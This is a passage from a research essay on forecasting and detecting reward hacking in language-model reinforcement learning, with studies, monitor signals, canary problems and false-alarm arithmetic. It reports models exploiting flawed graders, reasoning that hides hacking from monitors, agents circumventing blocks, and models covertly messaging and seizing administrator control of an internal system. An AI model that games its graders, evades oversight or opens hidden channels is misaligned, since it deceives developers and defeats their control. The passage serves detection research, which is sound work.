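The documents taught the models about the exploits but mostly did not make them more likely to hack before reinforcement learning, unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. Asking the GPT-OSS models to explain the exploits, as Beigi and colleagues did with their models, might therefore have raised a false alarm. One of several possible causes of the difference between the model families is that OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models, while the Olmo models had not yet been through their developers' post-training.

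Golechha and colleagues also had to change the training settings to get hacking from documents alone. They used larger groups of rollouts and let each update raise the probability of sampled text further. They also switched to harder problems, which made hacking more consistent, as the experiments by Lyu and colleagues would suggest. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model, the larger Olmo model still hacked, but its reasoning more often read as though it were solving the problem honestly. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore catch hacking in one run and miss it in another that differs only in this penalty.

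Ordinary training text may also affect the starting rate. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing a model's tendency to hack, without demonstrating any hacks, could make hacking more or less common. A forecaster who finds such documents in the training data still has to measure their effect.

### When the expected exploit did not appear

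Before it turned to fine-tuning, EleutherAI tried several ways to get Qwen 3 models to hack through reinforcement learning, including giving the model feedback and a second attempt, changing the mix of exploits, and changing the training settings. None produced a high rate of hacking without a prompt to look for exploits. In the run it plotted, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure graders grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks behind that gap were real attempts at the task, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

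EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. A test of ability alone would not have predicted this difference. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's low rate is related to the slow learning in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs, although those used smaller Qwen models.

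But Qwen models do learn exploits in some settings. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B found the Overwrite loophole in every run without a countermeasure. One likely reason is that their loophole worked on all 992 problems, while EleutherAI spread 26 types of exploit over about 750 problems, or roughly 29 problems per type. Each of EleutherAI's exploits could therefore earn reward in only a few groups, and learning one would help with the rest only if the model acquired a general habit of looking for flaws. GPT-OSS 20B's behavior also varied between studies. It applied what it had learned to new exploits in EleutherAI's tests but did not learn to hack from documents in the UK study. How readily a model exploits one set of graders therefore does not reliably predict how it will behave with another.

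### Exploits missing from the list

The main objection to these forecasts is that most of them, including exposure and SimHack, cover only listed exploits. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a case where such a list would have been little help. OpenAI had trained a model with a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the model mentioned them more often, and so did later models trained on its outputs. This resembles Prime Intellect's experiments with secretly rewarded words, except that nobody had chosen which words to reward.

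Adding each surprise to the list helps mainly to catch the same problem again. After its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests examine a trained model rather than forecast a run, but they too are less useful when the next problem takes a different form.

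Developers can search much more broadly. In the goblin case, a developer could have scored thousands of the starting model's answers and, for every word, compared the average scores of answers with and without it. This uses the same covariance as trait hitchhiking and needs no list of suspicious words, but the model must already use a word often enough for it to appear in the sample. For graders that run code, attacking agents can search for exploits, though they may miss some.

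Even a thorough search can become outdated during the run. Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. OpenAI's models passed messages through an internal software management system and later gained administrator control of it. This went on for more than two months before a crash exposed them. OpenAI revoked their access and patched the flaws, but within days the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

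Developers can also track signals that do not depend on a particular exploit, such as the gap between reward and true score, where a true score exists. Anthropic also measured how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. The model did so in most long coding episodes from the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little afterwards, so it gave no obvious warning in the run where some environments encouraged credential guessing. The average could have hidden a rise confined to those environments, so developers would need to track the rate separately for each type of environment.

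Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a more direct test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. As Rogero summarizes it, they fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 to hold certain beliefs about what people want and what the grader prefers, then observed which it followed when the two conflicted. It increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. Such a rise could be an early sign of exploits that nobody has described, but it would not show in which environment or at what step they will appear. EleutherAI has proposed a simpler check, which is to add easily exploitable problems, called canaries, to an evaluation set and watch whether the model starts to exploit them.

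Researchers can test any of these methods by developing it on some types of exploit and scoring it on others. EleutherAI's 13 held-out types are a start, but the same team wrote both sets and put hints in all the problem descriptions. A harder test would hold out exploits that models later discovered in real runs, because the designers failed to anticipate them.

### How many alarms would be right

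A signal that works well in planted experiments may produce mostly false alarms when exploits seldom take over. Suppose 5 of 100 runs turn to exploiting, and a signal flags 90% of those runs and 10% of the other 95. On average it raises 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about a third of its alarms are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the number of exploiting runs if both flagging rates stay the same.

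| Runs that turn to exploiting, out of 100 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Experiments with planted exploits are often near the bottom of this table. Lyu and colleagues' precision of 92% comes from a set of runs in which more than half had an onset of exploiting. The same threshold would be much less precise in ordinary training if few runs started exploiting.

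The signal performs worse when some exploits are unlisted. If it covers only half of the exploits that take over, it catches an average of 2.25 of the 5 runs that turn to exploiting, and only 19% of its alarms are correct. The chance that an unflagged run turns to exploiting also rises from 0.6% to 3.1%.

A second test on the flagged runs would reduce false alarms. With full coverage, the signal flags 14 runs on average. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it would keep about 4 exploiting runs and 1 healthy one, raising the share of correct alarms to 81%. Human reviewers may do worse than a second test, because they can easily get used to dismissing alarms when two out of three are false.
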